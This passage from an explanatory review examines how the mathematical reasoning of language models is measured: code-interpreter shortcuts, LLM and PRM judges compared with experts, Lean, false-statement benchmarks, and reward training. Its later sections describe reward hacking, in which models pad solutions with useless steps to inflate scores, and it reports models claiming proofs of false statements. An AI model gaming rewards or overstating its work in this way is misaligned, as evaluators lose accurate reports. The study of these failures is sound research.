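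The change in miss rate is more consistent, with a rise in all seven models. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, this would happen by chance once in 128 times. The evidence is probably weaker than that figure suggests, because all seven models worked on the same problems and had the same judge, so an error in either could push all the results in one direction.

### The size of the effect

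The average miss rate was 46.2% without the interpreter and 48.8% with it, so most of the missing steps are missing whether or not the model can run code. An increase of 2.6 points on such a high base is hard to interpret without reading the solutions, and it could partly reflect a change of method.

A more serious problem with PRM accuracy is that, without tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.0% and the much stronger GPT-5 only 57.5%. The researchers suspect that the PRM is unreliable on long solutions in which a model corrects its own mistakes.

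This explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens their own comparison. A code interpreter can change the length and style of a solution, so the PRM may be unreliable in a different way for each version. One of Claude Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter is full of remarks about fixing its program, such as "my implementation has issues". The PRM was trained on GPT-4's solutions to high-school competition problems, and may give low scores to unfamiliar text like this even when the mathematics is sound.

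That might help explain why the measures differ so much on Claude Opus 4. The interpreter lowered its PRM accuracy by 20.1 points, but GPT-5 picked the tool-using solution in 58.6% of comparisons. The same solution by Claude Opus 4 still has a real fault, because it tested a candidate formula in *n* for *n* = 2, 3 and 4, then verified the pattern instead of proving it.

### The audit of high-risk solutions

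The researchers then selected 70 tool-using solutions to read themselves, ten from each model. These had the highest miss rates among the model's solutions that had the right answer, lost to the base version in the win-rate comparison and contained an error according to the PRM. Two of the researchers read them independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%).

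The audit shows that the measures can detect solutions that replace a derivation with the output of code. This fault was more common in solutions by Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini than in those by the Gemini models. The readers also collected phrases that tended to come before it, such as "one checks numerically", but GPT-5 often made the substitution without any such phrase.

The 54.3% can't be used to estimate how common the fault is, because these 70 solutions were the most suspicious by three measures. Even so, the readers didn't find the fault in 32 of them. The sample is also small, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

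The audit's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. If the readers had also checked solutions that the measures did not flag, they could have seen whether the fault was rarer there. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a study of "solution hacking", their term for reaching a right answer by search, enumeration or guessing without a valid derivation. Experts with doctorates labelled solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry without seeing the automatic verdicts. They found a shortcut in 63 (66%) of the 95 solutions that the final panel of LLM judges flagged, and in 40 (20%) of the 198 that it passed. A flag from this panel is therefore informative, although the panel also missed many shortcuts.

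A comparison group for Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' audit should also include solutions written without tools. The same filters could be reversed to select base solutions that lost to the tool-using version, contained an error according to the PRM and had the highest miss rates. Models without an interpreter can also generalise from a few cases, or assert a bound without proof, as o4-mini did in the lame king problem. If readers found the fault in 38 of 70 of these solutions too, there would be little reason to attribute it to the interpreter.

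### The step-removal test

In the step-removal test, the researchers deleted random steps from solutions that the PRM had passed, and counted how often its new verdicts on the two damaged versions agreed. A PRM could score 100% by passing every damaged solution or by rejecting every one, so the result doesn't show whether the PRM detected the missing steps.

The figures for individual models are also hard to interpret as a measure of damage. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreement was 78% with 5% of the steps removed and 81% with 20% removed. For Claude Opus 4, it fell from 92% to 75%. All the pairs agreed before any steps were removed, so removing even 5% gave Gemini 2.0 Flash's two solutions different verdicts in 22% of cases.

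When comparing the two versions, which one these disagreements favor matters more than how many there are. Suppose 19 of 100 pairs get different verdicts. If the base version passes in ten of them and the tool-using version in nine, the deletions create a gap of only 1 point. If the split is 15 to 4, the gap is 11 points, about twice the study's average difference in PRM accuracy. Publishing each version's pass rate after the deletions would answer both questions.

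### The researchers' replies and limits

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that the average gaps are moderate. They argue that the true effect is partly hidden because some PyMath problems don't trigger the fault and the measures aren't very sensitive to it. They may well be right, since random errors in the judge's verdicts make a real difference look smaller. But an insensitive measure biased against code could also produce a small gap where there is no real difference.

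They also say that they use several measures because no single one is enough. The measures have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is more convincing than any one result. But they are not fully independent, because GPT-5 judged both the win rate and the miss rate, and all three reasoning measures could be affected by the way a model writes when it has run code.

They acknowledge that they studied only one tool, read few solutions by hand and tested their remedies on only one model, GPT-4.1. The seven models are also well behind the leading models of late 2026.

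### What the joint pattern supports

The GPT-5 results support the researchers' claim best. With the interpreter, GPT-5's accuracy rose but all three reasoning measures got worse. Chance would not easily explain the win-rate gap, and the few additional problems GPT-5 solved can't account for the rise in its miss rate. GPT-4.1-mini's reasoning measures changed in the same direction, but its accuracy didn't improve. It is reasonable to conclude that both models tended to write less complete solutions when the interpreter was available, on problems chosen to encourage this.

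The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for every model. The study measured only what the models wrote, but Megagon Labs' summary for general readers, *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, says that tools can hurt a model's "reasoning ability". A model that has found the answer with a script may write a shorter explanation even if it could have given a full proof.

An interpreter could also make solutions worse in more than one way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separated the benefit of running a tool from the harm done by the prompt format and by the procedure for calling the tool. When the questions contained distracting material, the calling procedure lowered performance, and the benefit of the tool often didn't make up for it. Some of the effect in PyMath could have the same cause. Researchers could test this by adding a third version of each model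 that has the instructions and format for calling the interpreter but gets no useful output from it.

### Would the models have reasoned better without the shortcut?

Tool-induced myopia implies that a model could have written a better argument if it hadn't relied on the tool. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested this with a single added sentence, which told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. (They also tried preference training.)

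The sentence had little effect. The miss rate fell from 49.9% to 49.4%, while accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1% and PRM accuracy from 85.9% to 82.9%. The paper describes the win rate as improving from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the first figure is against the base version and the second is against the ordinary tool-using version, where 50% would mean no improvement. Even with 1,000 pairs, 52.7% is within the margin of error of 50%.

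No other team appears to have repeated the comparison with and without an interpreter. The closest study, by Ren and colleagues, doesn't isolate the effect of tools. In it, eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to competition problems and harder questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the only model also tested in the interpreter study.

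Some of these shortcuts are sound. In one example, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested the odd numbers nearby and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the result is certain, because a number has only one prime factorisation. The search for six consecutive integers with n up to 1,000 doesn't give the same certainty, because it doesn't rule out larger values of n.

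Ren and colleagues also told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. As the instructions became stricter, the share of solutions with a shortcut fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both right and free of shortcuts fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, while the models declined to solve 22.5% of the problems. On these problems, the models seem to have used shortcuts mostly in place of reasoning they couldn't do.

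The result was different for competition mathematics, which is closer to PyMath. There, one version of the instructions asked models to show that their answer was necessary or unique, and this raised the share of correct solutions without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%. So models may sometimes take a shortcut on problems where they could have given a proper derivation.

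## Checking automatic judges against experts and proof checkers

The code-interpreter study used GPT-5 for two of its three reasoning measures, so its results depend on how well GPT-5 judges mathematical arguments. Researchers can test a judge by having experts grade the same solutions and comparing the verdicts. The comparison is informative only if the experts are consistent with each other and it accounts for chance agreement.

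### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judges on 200 olympiad proofs, 57 of which experts had passed. A judge that failed every proof would agree with the experts 71.5% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

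Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge that fails everything has a kappa of 0. GPT-OSS-120B, an inexpensive open-weight model, agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the proofs. Its chance agreement was about 56%, so its kappa was (0.875 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 0.72.

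Kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense for marks from 0 to 7, where 6 against 7 is a much smaller disagreement than 0 against 7. *Quadratic weighted kappa* uses the squared difference between marks instead:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two graders' marks) ÷ (the same average with their marks paired at random)

A three-point disagreement therefore counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The choice of statistic can greatly change how closely a judge appears to agree with experts. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM judge and a panel of experts chose the same level on a five-level scale 66.7% of the time, but their weighted kappa was 0.84.

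### How consistent the experts are

Dekoninck and colleagues had two experts grade about 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, their collection of model-written competition proofs. The two gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 90.4% of them. If both graders make mistakes at the same rate *p*, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

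This gives an error rate of about 5% per grader. Experts passed 43% of the corpus, so chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80.

The true error rate is probably higher than 5%, because the graders' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error, and some errors are subtle enough for both graders to overlook. The formula counts those cases as correct verdicts. Even at a 5% error rate, a perfect judge would agree with only 95% of the labels.

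To reach this level of agreement, four experienced graders first marked about 300 proofs, and the researchers used their feedback to revise the guidelines. Graders could also decline a proof that they found too convoluted. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement varied more on graduate-level graph theory, with a kappa between 0.48 and 0.83 depending on the pair of experts. These figures are rough because they come from only 11 proof problems. The experts and the automatic judge disagreed most about proofs that were long-winded or nearly complete.

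### Yes-or-no verdicts on whole proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues then gave 292 proofs from the corpus to a range of LLM judges. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and the researchers took the majority verdict. Two experts agree with each other about as often. The margin of error is about 3 points, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 or a human expert is the better judge.

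Some other judges did much worse. Experts had passed 36% of these proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would agree with them 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below that baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6%. Grok 4 was close to GPT-5 at 88.3%. GPT-5's result therefore may not hold for other LLM judges.

Three of the four models that both wrote and judged proofs were also least accurate when judging their own. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of the proofs by each other model. One likely reason is that a model that makes an error while writing a proof will often miss the same error while grading. This problem differs from a bias toward the model's own style, and comparing two solutions by the same model doesn't remove it, because the judge may miss errors in both.

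Adding the official solution to the prompt did little to improve the judges' accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and the changes for seven other judges ranged from −2.7 to +4.7 points. The researchers considered the gains too small to be significant. Krumdick and colleagues had found that expert references helped every judge they tested, but many of their questions had short answers that a judge could compare with the reference. An official proof shows one valid approach, and a judge still has to find the error in a proof that takes a different approach.

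The researchers also used the corpus to test side-by-side comparison, the method behind win rates. They had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose the best. The share of problems where the chosen proof was correct rose from 26% to 36% when o4-mini graded each proof separately, and to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs in a tournament. So a judge can be better at choosing between two proofs than at grading either one alone, which supports using win rates for relative comparisons.

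### Partial marks and planted errors

LLM judges did much worse in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers planted errors, such as a lemma used without justification, in the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each error matched a deduction in the official-style marking scheme, which awards 0 to 7 points per problem. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions.

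Two experts marked the solutions independently. They gave the same mark to 58% of them and were within one point on 85%, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Fourteen models marked the same solutions. Even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, every model had a kappa below 0.70, the study's minimum for automated scoring. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

Several differences could explain why these judges look so much weaker than GPT-5 does on the Open Proof Corpus:

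- **The task.** A yes-or-no grader only has to notice that the search solution to the consecutive-integers problem lacks a bound on n. A grader with seven marks to give must also decide what the correct list and the checks are worth without the bound. Two graders who award 2 and 4 points disagree here, but both would fail the solution.
- **The errors.** A planted error sits inside a proof that is otherwise sound and reads like expert work. When a model fails on its own, there are probably more signs of trouble. The way errors are planted matters too: models had a weighted kappa 0.07 higher when another model had planted the errors than when people had.
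- **The judges.** With the same prompt and marking scheme, and the most common of 16 marks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.66, Gemini 3 Pro 0.46 and Kimi K2.5 only 0.27. Kimi's marks were on average 2.2 points too high, and DeepSeek's 0.7 too low.

No study has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Agreement among the experts was about 0.80 for verdicts and 0.76 for marks, so partial marking doesn't seem to have made the task much harder for people. However, the two statistics aren't strictly comparable, and 48 solutions to six problems is a small sample.

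Extra information didn't help every model. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts less when they had the reference and marking scheme, because they often failed to follow the reference and invented content. Some models did better with a more elaborate procedure, in which the model writes an argument for each of the eight possible marks, then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, rating the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, but left DeepSeek's at 0.66.

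### When the average is right but the verdicts are wrong

Automatic judges can also mislead when they grade university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems, in fields from analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, and seven LLM judges graded the same ones. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

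The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of the seven judges. But DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These errors partly cancel in the total:

0.677 × 0.877 + 0.323 × 0.396 = 0.722

DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the experts on about 21% of individual proofs, but its pass rate was off by only 4.5 points because the proofs it wrongly passed and wrongly failed largely cancelled out. How far these errors cancel depends on the mix of correct and incorrect proofs. With the same error rates, DeepSeek-V3 would pass 54% of the proofs by a weak model whose true pass rate was 30%, and 85% of the proofs by a strong model whose true pass rate was 95%, so the gap between the two models would shrink from 65 points to 31.

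GPT-5.2 Pro matched expert grades best across the widest range of fields, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

The judges scored proofs too high in some fields and too low in others. In combinatorics, scores on a 0-to-1 scale were too high by an average of 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that experts accept unstated steps in routine contour integrals, while the judges penalise them. A judge that is reliable in one field may therefore need a separate check in another.

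They also tested whether a different rubric would improve the grading. One rubric allowed steps that any specialist would consider trivial, and the other held proofs to the standards of a particular course. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first and 0.67 under the second. The researchers conclude that a judge's own standard of rigour largely overrides its instructions. However, the experts had graded only by the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second faithfully should have agreed with them less. The small change suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly ignored the stricter rules, but it doesn't show that better rubrics can't help.

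### Marking schemes and juries

Experience with the 2026 USAMO suggests the opposite. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe grading models' proofs for MathArena, a platform for evaluating mathematical models. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each of the six problems. Several drafts were so rigid that they excluded small variations on valid approaches, and the researchers substantially rewrote most of them. Even then, small faults in the wording misled the automatic judges and caused much of their disagreement with human graders.

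These findings can both be true. The rubrics in the university-level study changed the general standard of rigour, while a competition marking scheme specifies which steps earn points. A judge may ignore a change in the general standard but follow a marking scheme too literally.

MathArena used a jury of three models to reduce individual biases. If their marks for a solution were within two points of each other, the lowest mark counted, because the researchers had found LLM judges too generous. Otherwise, each judge saw all three evaluations and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. The two-point limit resulted from a bug, and the researchers recommend one point for future grading. People then reviewed every solution. The table shows the final human score for three models' solutions, and the score each automatic method would have given.

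| Grader | GPT-5.4's solutions | Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions | Claude Opus 4.6's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

All the judges agreed about GPT-5.4's solutions, which were nearly all correct, but they differed on weaker solutions. Gemini scored its own solutions 11 points too high and Claude's 19 points too high, so general leniency explains its errors better than favouritism. As a single judge, GPT-5.4 did as well as the jury.

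The close match between the jury and human scores somewhat overstates the jury's accuracy, because the human reviewers could read the jury's explanations. For the two geometry problems, where many solutions had pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every relevant fault, so they would also have missed any error that all three models overlooked.

### Cheap judges

An inexpensive model can be a good judge. In the August 2026 study of 200 olympiad proofs, Grayzel gave each judge a reference solution and compared its pass-or-fail verdicts with the experts'. GPT-OSS-120B had a kappa of 0.72 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.68, a difference well within the margin of error. Judging all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7.

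The choice of best judge was less stable. GPT-OSS-120B came first among the three cheap judges on the 200 proofs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first on the full set of 1,000. On a different collection of 435 proofs, Gemma-4-31B went from last to first and DeepSeek from first to last. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement also varied between 83% and 88% across repeated runs on the same 200 proofs. A ranking from one small sample is therefore weak evidence of which judge is best.

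The rule for combining judges had a more predictable effect. When a proof needed a pass from all three cheap judges, 85.5% of the proofs that passed had also passed with the experts, but the rule rejected 22% of the proofs the experts had passed. A majority vote rejected just 9% of those, but only 74.4% of the proofs it passed had the experts' approval. Someone looking for false-positive solutions would prefer the unanimous rule, since wrongly passing a proof is the worse mistake. Even so, the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that rule passed.

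Many of those disagreements were borderline. Of the 45 proofs that all three judges passed and the experts failed, 32 had an expert mark of 4 or 5 out of 7. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give a mostly correct proof with a real gap either a 1 or a 6, and 6 was a pass.

### Correcting a reported rate

When a judge's error rates are known, researchers can use them to estimate the true share of flawed solutions. They need two numbers from a sample that experts have graded. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound solutions that it clears. The flagged solutions are a mixture of real flaws and false alarms:

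flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge flags 12% of solutions, catches 80% of flawed ones and clears 95% of sound ones. The estimate is then:

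(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75 = 9.3%

Among 1,000 solutions, about 93 are flawed, and the judge flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 sound ones, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong.

The same correction works for win rates, with experts' preferences in place of sound and flawed solutions. If a judge agrees with experts 80% of the time whichever solution they prefer, an observed win rate of 58.6% corresponds to a true win rate of (0.586 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.60, or 64%.

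The estimate is less precise than it looks because the error rates come from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With 1,000 judged solutions and an expert-graded sample of 100 flawed and 100 sound ones, the interval around the 9.3% estimate runs from roughly 3% to 15%. Judging a million solutions instead of 1,000 would barely narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Having experts grade more sound solutions would narrow it more.

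The formula also fails when a judge does no better than chance, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude this case. If the divisor is small but not zero, it magnifies every error in the inputs. With a divisor of 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points in the flagged rate becomes an error of 20 percentage points in the estimate.

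If an automatic judge reports a flaw rate of 0%, there could be no flaws or the judge could be missing them, and only human labels can show which. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents in which an LLM judge found no flaws even though people did. A judge that catches a fifth of the flaws and raises no false alarms would report a rate of 10% when the true rate is 50%.

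Comparisons between models can also mislead because a judge may have different error rates for each model. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions are flawed, with or without a code interpreter, and that the judge catches 80% of the flawed solutions in both cases. It correctly passes 95% of the sound solutions written without the interpreter, but only 85% of those written with it, because they are full of remarks about code. The judge will then flag 20% of the solutions written without the interpreter and 28% of those written with it. If we correct both rates for the judge's errors but assume that it passes 95% of sound solutions in both cases, we get estimates of 20% and 31%, which widens the false difference.

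*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B, so using the same judge error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was ahead. Having experts grade a sample from each model fixes this, but it removes much of the saving from using an automatic judge.

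The audit in the code-interpreter study can't provide these error rates, because it covered only flagged solutions from the version with tools.

Finally, the formula treats the experts' verdicts as correct. If experts wrongly fail some sound proofs, a judge that correctly passes them will seem to have missed errors, and the correction will be too large.

### Proofs that a computer can check

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its checker accepts only complete arguments, so it has no position bias, and confident prose can't make it accept a flawed proof.

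Lean certifies that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. For the consecutive-integers problem, that statement would be that every positive n with the required property is 1, 2 or 6. The search solution can't prove this, because its script stops at n = 1,000. But if someone added the condition n ≤ 1,000 to the statement, the search would prove it and Lean would accept the proof, so a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

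Lean also doesn't check any explanation written alongside the proof. A model could produce a valid formal proof and then describe it in prose that skips the main step. This hardly matters to a reader who wants to know that the result is true, but a measure of written reasoning has to grade the prose.

Formal proofs have also been harder for models to write than prose proofs. In 2025 Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct prose proofs for nearly 83% of a sample of problems from the Putnam, a university competition. The best formal-proof model in their comparison solved less than 19% of the full collection. A failed formal proof is therefore poor evidence that a model's prose argument is wrong.

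MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark now tests whether models can formally prove results from recent research papers. Dekoninck and colleagues have a researcher with Lean experience compare each formal statement with the paper's claim, and a separate program ensures that the model hasn't changed the statement's meaning. The September 2026 edition has 53 problems, all chosen because a formal proof seemed feasible. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of them, the highest share among the leading models.

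### False statements

Another way to avoid judging a difficult proof is to ask for a proof of something false. Suppose the task is to prove that {1, …, 6} and {2, …, 7} are the only solutions to the consecutive-integers problem. Since {6, …, 11} also works, any claimed proof must contain an error, and a grader can mark it wrong without finding the error.

MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark applies this idea to research mathematics. Its statements are conjectures and predictions that recent papers have refuted. In one example, the model must try to prove that a certain kind of finite group exists in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. An LLM judge only has to classify what the model did:

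- 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement
- 1 point for quietly proving a different statement
- 2 points for admitting that the proof is incomplete or that the statement needed changing
- 3 points for recognising that the statement is false

This is a much easier task than grading a proof. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements were the human's mistakes. Three other LLM judges each agreed with the original judge on at least 96.9% of responses.

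The table gives the latest scores for four models.

| Model | BrokenArXiv, October 2026 | ArXivLean, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% | 39.6% |

A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would earn 2 points out of 3 on every problem, or 66.7%. Kimi and Gemini scored below that, so they would have done better by giving up on every problem. Gemini came second on ArXivLean and scored 83.0% on MathArena's final-answer questions in October, so a model can be good at mathematics in general and still claim proofs that it doesn't have.

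The best models now claim to have proved false statements much less often. GPT-6 Astra never did so in its 168 responses on the August edition. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and reported that it couldn't find a proof in the other 91. GPT-6.1 Sol made no such false claims on that edition either.

BrokenArXiv can show that a model claims too much, but it can't detect a gap in an argument for a true statement. A model could score 100% on it and still write the search solution, which has such a gap even though its list of three sets is correct.

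## What happens when models are trained on these measures

A PRM or LLM judge can also supply the reward for training a model, which then learns to write solutions that score well. Errors in the measure matter more in training than in evaluation. If a PRM gives high scores to a rare kind of bad solution, the average score over ordinary solutions hardly changes. But a model trained on those scores may write more and more solutions of that kind, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

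### What an answer check rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts each problem several times, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The six-step proof and the search solution to the consecutive-integers problem would both get a reward of 1, so training would reinforce them equally.

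*Beyond Correctness* puts the problem in a formula. Suppose a model reasons validly in a fraction α of its attempts and always gets those right, and that its invalid reasoning reaches the right answer with probability ε. Then:

expected reward = α + ε(1 − α)

If a model reasons validly in 50% of attempts (α) and its flawed attempts reach the right answer 20% of the time (ε), its expected reward is 0.6. The model can raise this to 0.7 by reasoning validly in 62.5% of attempts. It can also reach 0.7 without reasoning any better, if 40% of its flawed attempts reach the right answer.

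Xie and colleagues estimated how often this kind of reward encourages wrong steps and penalises correct ones. They had an LLM judge check each step in 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote for training problems. Half of the solutions with right answers (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. In those 388 solutions, 18.2% of steps were wrong but would have been rewarded. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of steps were correct but would have been penalised.

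### Scores that rise while accuracy falls

*Beyond Correctness* tested an obvious remedy, adding PRM scores to the reward, and found that it lowered accuracy. It averaged each solution's step scores and added the result to the answer reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 49.9% with the answer reward alone to 47.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 23.6% to 15.7% for a small Llama model. This happened even though the PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is fairly good at finding errors in finished solutions. The Qwen model's answers became longer and longer, with repetitive steps that raised the average score.

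For example, the search solution's four illustrative step scores averaged 0.79. If the model adds ten true but useless steps, such as "7·8 = 56", and each scores 0.99, the average rises to 0.93 even though the solution still has no bound on n.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model on process reward model scores alone, without checking final answers. The reward climbed quickly while accuracy on test problems fell. The answers became very long, and a measure of repeated word sequences came close to its maximum.

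Their solution is a reward that padding can't increase. The PRM estimates *h*, the probability that a step goes wrong given that all the earlier steps were right, and the reward for the step is:

step reward = log(1 − h)

This is never above zero, so an extra step can only lower the total. Ten needless steps with an *h* of 1% each lower it by about 0.1. With this reward and no answer check, the model scored 77.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.6% for a standard PRM and 76.2% for the answer check alone. It solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 3 for the standard PRM and 9 for the answer check alone.

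These figures show better answers, but not necessarily better reasoning. The PRM's training data came from *Math-Shepherd*, whose rollout labels measure the chance of eventual success. Zhang and colleagues report that the model used more phrases such as "let's check" as it improved, which they interpret as useful self-reflection. Results from rubric training suggest that the same phrases can also be a symptom of reward hacking.

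Reward hacking can also make answers shorter. If each extra step is another chance to lose reward, a model may earn the most reward by writing fewer steps. Xie and colleagues saw an extreme case while testing their method, which rewards individual steps. When they stopped adjusting each step's reward for how other attempts had done on that step, the model ended up putting its whole solution into a single step. Its average accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 72.5% for the full method.

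### Rewarding matches with a reference solution

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested a reward that resembles the miss rate. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school word problems. The reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

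Final-answer accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when the researchers rewarded only the final answer. But on 45 test questions, only 22% of the solutions had logically valid reasoning, compared with 40% after answer-only training and 56% before any training. According to the paper's abstract, validity improved, but the results table shows that it fell. The drop from 56% is too large to be due to chance, though the difference from 40% could be. The solutions were also further from the reference length, and often repeated steps or contradicted themselves.

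Giving the final answer a small weight seems to have helped. With 90% of the reward for matching steps and 10% for the answer, 60% of the solutions were valid and accuracy was 61.1%. This is possibly because correct calculations can earn the reward for matching steps even when they don't fit together, but must lead to the correct answer to earn the rest.

### Using a PRM as a filter

The method that *Beyond Correctness* proposes, called PROF, uses the PRM only to choose which attempts the model learns from:

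1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The PRM scores the steps of each attempt, and the researchers average them. They subtract a penalty if the attempt has only one step or far too many.
3. Among attempts with right answers, they keep those with the highest averages. Among attempts with wrong answers, they keep either the lowest or a random selection.
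4. They keep similar numbers of right and wrong attempts where possible, and train on these with the ordinary answer reward.

If 10 of 16 attempts are right and the researchers keep 8, they would keep the four right attempts with the best step scores and four wrong ones. A high PRM score doesn't increase an attempt's reward, which limits the benefit of padding. But it makes the attempt more likely to be kept, so the model still has some incentive to write steps that the PRM scores highly.

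The filter misses many flawed solutions. In 2,000 samples from the untrained 7B model, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the solutions with correct answers. Discarding the half of these solutions with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% for a random half. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed.

Training with PROF raised the 7B model's average accuracy to 51.7%, from 49.9% with the answer reward alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked right-answer solutions to test problems and found flawed reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 8% for the model trained without PROF. If these rates are comparable with the 26.3% before training, most of the drop in flawed reasoning came from ordinary training on final answers.

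A difference between 8% and 6% is also hard to distinguish from chance. Shrinking the 95% margin of error to two percentage points would take about 1,250 independent correct answers from each model. Claude had no part in the training, so the result doesn't depend on the PRM's scores, but the researchers acknowledge that Claude can't fully replace careful human judgment.

In another test, a model continued solutions from each step and reached the right answer more often when the steps came from the PROF-trained model. This is evidence that the steps were more useful, but not that they were valid, since a model can recover from an invalid step.

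Which version of the filter worked better depended on the model. For the small Llama model, choosing wrong attempts at random gave 25.4% accuracy, while choosing those with the lowest PRM scores gave 22.7%. The answer reward alone gave 23.6%. The PRM came from the Qwen family and may have been less reliable on Llama's solutions.

### Rubrics aimed at miracle steps

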